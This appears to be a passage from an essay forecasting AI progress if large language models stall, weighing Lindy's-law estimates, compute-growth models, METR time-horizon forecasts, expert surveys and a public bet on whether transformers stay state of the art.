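Alexander expects hardly any delay. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he concludes that extrapolating from LLM scaling is the best way to forecast AI even if LLMs never reach AGI, because a successor would continue from roughly where LLMs stopped.

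Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), expects a longer search. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on a bigger version of the same recipe to work better. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and thought current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". In his view, they generalise far worse than people, who can learn a new skill from little experience. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

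Sutskever then qualified this on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. On this view, LLMs could follow their scaling laws for years and never become the kind of learner he has in mind. He has a commercial interest in this view, since SSI has raised $3 billion to look for a different method.

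Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how a brain-like AI might work, expects a jump. He thinks LLMs will never reach superintelligence (AI much better than people at figuring things out in almost every field), and that researchers have yet to discover a simpler, far more efficient learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. In 2025 he guessed this would take 5 to 25 years, close to Sutskever's range. But he thinks training such a system to human level would take about a thousandth of the compute LLM developers used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training run with a public estimate used 25,000 times that smaller amount.

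Byrnes expects the new approach to go from looking irrelevant to superintelligence within two years. LLMs gain many human abilities easily by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. He argues that its developers would have solved the hard problems by the time it could do useful intellectual work. They could then make it larger and faster and run many copies, so the jump wouldn't depend on AI improving its own design.

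One objection is that developers would already have used size, speed and copies to make up for the method's weaknesses, so they would have little left to add once it became useful. Byrnes replies that progress would be smooth only if some obstacle was slow to remove but still allowed impressive results along the way, and he can't think of one. The need for real-world experience seems a plausible example, because adding chips doesn't make that experience faster to gather.

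Byrnes's compute estimate is also doubtful. He thinks something like a single gaming processor might be enough. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a model with a one-byte parameter for each synapse would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100 chips. Counting synapses as parameters is crude, so this comparison doesn't refute him. The brain shows that an efficient learner is possible, but no measured AI method has reduced compute by nearly as much as he expects.

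Some of Byrnes's readers concluded from his doubts about LLMs that AGI may be further off. One argued that the success of LLMs is the only reason to expect AGI soon, so if they fizzle, there is no strong reason to expect a much better approach within 5 or 10 years. This reader added that neuroscientists have studied the brain for far longer without finding its algorithm. Another replied that compute has only recently become cheap enough for the search. A training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what a brain might do in a lifetime, now costs a few hundred thousand dollars. But based on cheap compute alone, this second reader wouldn't put the chance of the search succeeding within ten years above about 25%.

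To compare the three views, suppose that LLMs stall in 2028, when four more years at the old pace would have brought some milestone. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year, the milestone needs 625 times as much compute as developers had in 2028. (This leaves out better algorithms.)

| What happens after 2028 | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|
| Six months of confusion, then the old pace | Mid-2032 |
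| Ten-year search with no growth in compute, then the old pace | 2042 |
| Ten-year search while compute grows 2.5-fold a year, then a year of scaling up | 2039 |
| Ten-year search, then a jump within two years | 2038 to 2040 |

If companies keep building data centres during the search for a new approach and compute keeps growing, it will increase about 9,500-fold in ten years, far more than the milestone requires. A long search would therefore delay a milestone by less than the length of the search. It would also make a jump more likely, because more compute would be available when a new approach was found.

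### The Lindy estimate

Alexander estimates when a successor will arrive with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose a paradigm has lasted t years and will last T years in total, and that today is a random moment in its life. The fraction already over, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The paradigm ends within the next s years if T is less than t + s, which means that t/T is greater than t/(t + s). So:

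P(replacement within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning:

| Chance of a replacement | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | within 3 years | within 5 years |
| 50% | within 9 years | within 16 years |
| 75% | within 27 years | within 48 years |
| 90% | within 81 years | within 144 years |

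He stresses that, by the top row, someone who thinks AGI needs another invention on this scale should still give it a 25% chance of arriving in three to five years. That is about as soon as people who think LLMs will lead to AGI expect it. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats "we need a new paradigm" as a reason to stop worrying, but the same formula also gives a 25% chance that nothing replaces the transformer for 27 years.

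The result depends heavily on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning at length before answering (2024) and multi-layer networks (1967). Counting from 2024 gives a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months, and counting from 1967 gives the same chance within about 20 years. People who doubt LLMs disagree about how large a change AGI requires, which the formula can't determine.

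The gaps between landmarks on the list also shrink after 1967, from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. This may exaggerate how much progress is speeding up, because people remember recent advances in more detail, and a list made in 2060 might leave out the last two. A forecaster using the formula in 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. On Alexander's dates it came in 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of waiting at least that long, so this one case doesn't discredit it, but it does show that the median date is of little use to a forecaster.

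A new paradigm might also be as important as the transformer but still not be enough for AGI. If half of such paradigms would be enough, the chance of inventing a sufficient one within three years falls from 25% to about 13%.

Alexander's two arguments about timing are also hard to reconcile. He expects only a few months of confusion after a stall, but the Lindy formula gives about a 5% chance of a new paradigm within six months. His prediction of a quick recovery therefore assumes that somebody has already invented the successor and that laboratories would recognise it.

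### More researchers and harder discoveries

Later discoveries may be harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. Alexander replies that growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He thinks a successor will arrive sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and he expects AI systems to help too.

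This reply depends on research continuing to grow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a standard economic model of discovery:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A measures how good algorithms are, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The larger β is, the more past progress slows further progress. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, so algorithms keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if the compute used for experiments keeps growing exponentially. If an LLM stall frightened investors, that growth could stop just as the search for a successor began.

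More researchers may also add little if they all work on the same thing. Sutskever told Patel that scaling had drawn everyone towards one approach, leaving more companies than ideas. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, went further, saying that OpenAI set AGI back by perhaps five to ten years, partly because the excitement over LLMs drew attention from everything else. If LLMs stalled, many of these people would be free to try other methods, which is a reason to expect the search to speed up if funding continues.

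### From invention to use

Alexander says that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that a company willing to bet on a paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute for models the size of a human brain. Byrnes similarly says that in the five years from early LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4, companies had to build huge data centres and train many specialists, and that a successor could use both.

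Sutskever added that testing an idea can take little compute. Researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics processors. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to about two current ones. Patel objected that the transformer convinced people only as it kept working at larger scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others, because its larger rivals spend much of theirs on serving customers and many separate projects.

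Patel's objection seems the stronger one for forecasting. Existing data centres remove the construction delay, but researchers still have to identify the right idea. Neural speech recognition shows that decades can pass before the conditions exist for an idea to work. Once one company succeeds, the others should follow faster. Sutskever expects they wouldn't immediately know how the new system worked, but would know that something different was possible.

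### Catching up and moving on

Suppose researchers show that a successor works with 10^22 FLOP of training compute when LLM developers are using 10^26. If the successor's training compute grew fivefold a year, closing that 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years. But the chips already exist, so a company could close it with four runs, each ten times larger than the last. If each run took three months, including time to study the results, the successor would reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

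After that, it could grow only as fast as companies added chips or freed them from other uses. This table shows the difference for a method with a slope of 1/6:

| Period | Growth in training compute | Fall in reducible loss | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | 10,000-fold in one year | 78% in the year | 6 months |
| Moving on, at the recent pace | 5-fold a year | 24% a year | 2.9 years |
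| Moving on, with total chip supply | 2.5-fold a year | 14% a year | 5 years |
| Moving on, after a sharp slowdown | 1.5-fold a year | 7% a year | 11 years |

The scaling law is the same in every row. Someone who plotted the successor's progress by date would see a year of unusually fast progress and then a sudden slowdown. They might wrongly conclude that progress had sped up for good, and then that the successor had reached a limit too. Reasoning training had a similar early advantage because it started with a small share of the available compute.

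Alexander's prediction that a successor would improve at the same rate as LLMs therefore probably underestimates progress during the catch-up period, and it could overestimate later progress if limits on chips and power had slowed the growth of compute by then.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimate how much such a slowdown would matter for AI agents. They use METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an agent succeeds at 50% of the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

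In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Developers use compute both to train larger models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms, so more of it lengthens the horizon in two ways. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of OpenAI's research compute, since both grew at steady rates. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. When the model also counts human researchers, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

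The researchers checked the model on two families of LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently developers had divided compute between parameters and text. The points levelled off a little at the top, and two families aren't much evidence, as the researchers acknowledge.

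They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moves the forecast for agents that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays agents that complete them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slower period. If each increase in compute also helps less than the last, as the levelling off might suggest, agents that complete week-long tasks half the time are delayed by seven years instead of two.

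The dates may be too late, because METR has since found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before. The comparison between fast and slow compute growth is still useful, and it can also be used to estimate what a successor would add. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, so a successor ten times as efficient would lengthen it 2.8-fold. That equals about 10 months of progress at the old pace, or 21 months if growth in compute has halved. (The earlier figure of 17 months for a tenfold gain counted only growth in compute, while these figures also include improving algorithms.) Neither gain would make up for a four-year delay. To restore the old pace with half the growth in compute, a successor would have to double the exponent to about 0.9.

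The model assumes that a shortage of compute, not researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems that do research improve AI ever faster without more chips. If that happened, slower growth in compute would matter much less, and AI systems might themselves find the successor to large language models.

### Forecasting models and expert surveys

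AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. The group's December 2025 forecast for automated coding was about three to five years later than its previous model's, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then. Revising an assumption about LLM progress can therefore shift a forecast as much as a fairly long search for a successor to LLMs would.

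METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in under six years, whereas with a constant doubling time it never would. A successor to LLMs could abruptly change the parameter's value, and nobody can estimate the new value from LLM data. METR's own model has only eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to see but doesn't make a change of approach easier to predict.

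Surveys show that many researchers expect a change of approach. AAAI (2025), a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, combines the views of a panel with a survey of the field. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). According to The Decoder, the panel of 24 experienced researchers said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously, and have gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

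The 475 survey respondents were mostly academics (67%), with 19% from companies, and they answered before the advances of 2026. The question covered current AI approaches in general, not only LLMs. If their answers are taken literally, respondents also doubted some of the successors already under development, which is some evidence against Alexander's idea that laboratories already have suitable proposals. But the 76% figure doesn't measure when respondents expect a new approach to arrive, so a respondent could hold this view and still expect AGI within ten years.

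A forecaster can combine the two questions. If p is the chance that LLMs reach AGI by 2036, and q is the chance that a successor does so if LLMs don't, the total chance is p + (1 − p)q. The Lindy formula gives a 50% chance of a new paradigm within nine years, which leaves one year for scaling it up. If half of such paradigms would be enough for AGI, q is 25%. The table also shows a much lower and a much higher value:

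| Chance that a successor succeeds if LLMs don't (q) | Total if LLMs have a 60% chance | Total if LLMs have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 15% |
| 25% | 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% |

People who trust LLMs can change their minds about successors without changing their forecasts much, unless they become as confident as Alexander. For people who doubt LLMs, the forecast depends almost entirely on the successor, so their argument for long timelines has to address the successor as well as the limits of LLMs.

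### The wager on transformers

Two machine-learning researchers have an open public bet on whether language AI will change its approach. Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027.

In April 2026, traders in *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, gave Frankle's side a 64% chance. A nearly identical question on Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), stood at 98% in November 2025, though with only 19 forecasters. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers after deciding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

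The word "Transformer-like" may explain part of the gap between the two sites. Mixed designs such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use full attention in only some layers, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they count as Transformer-like. Some recurrent designs are mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention.

We will learn little from the result of Rush and Frankle's bet about whether scaling can continue after LLMs. If Rush won because of a mixed design, the winning model would still predict text and would need more text as it grew. If Frankle won, the best systems would still use a transformer, but they might have begun to learn mainly from their own experience.
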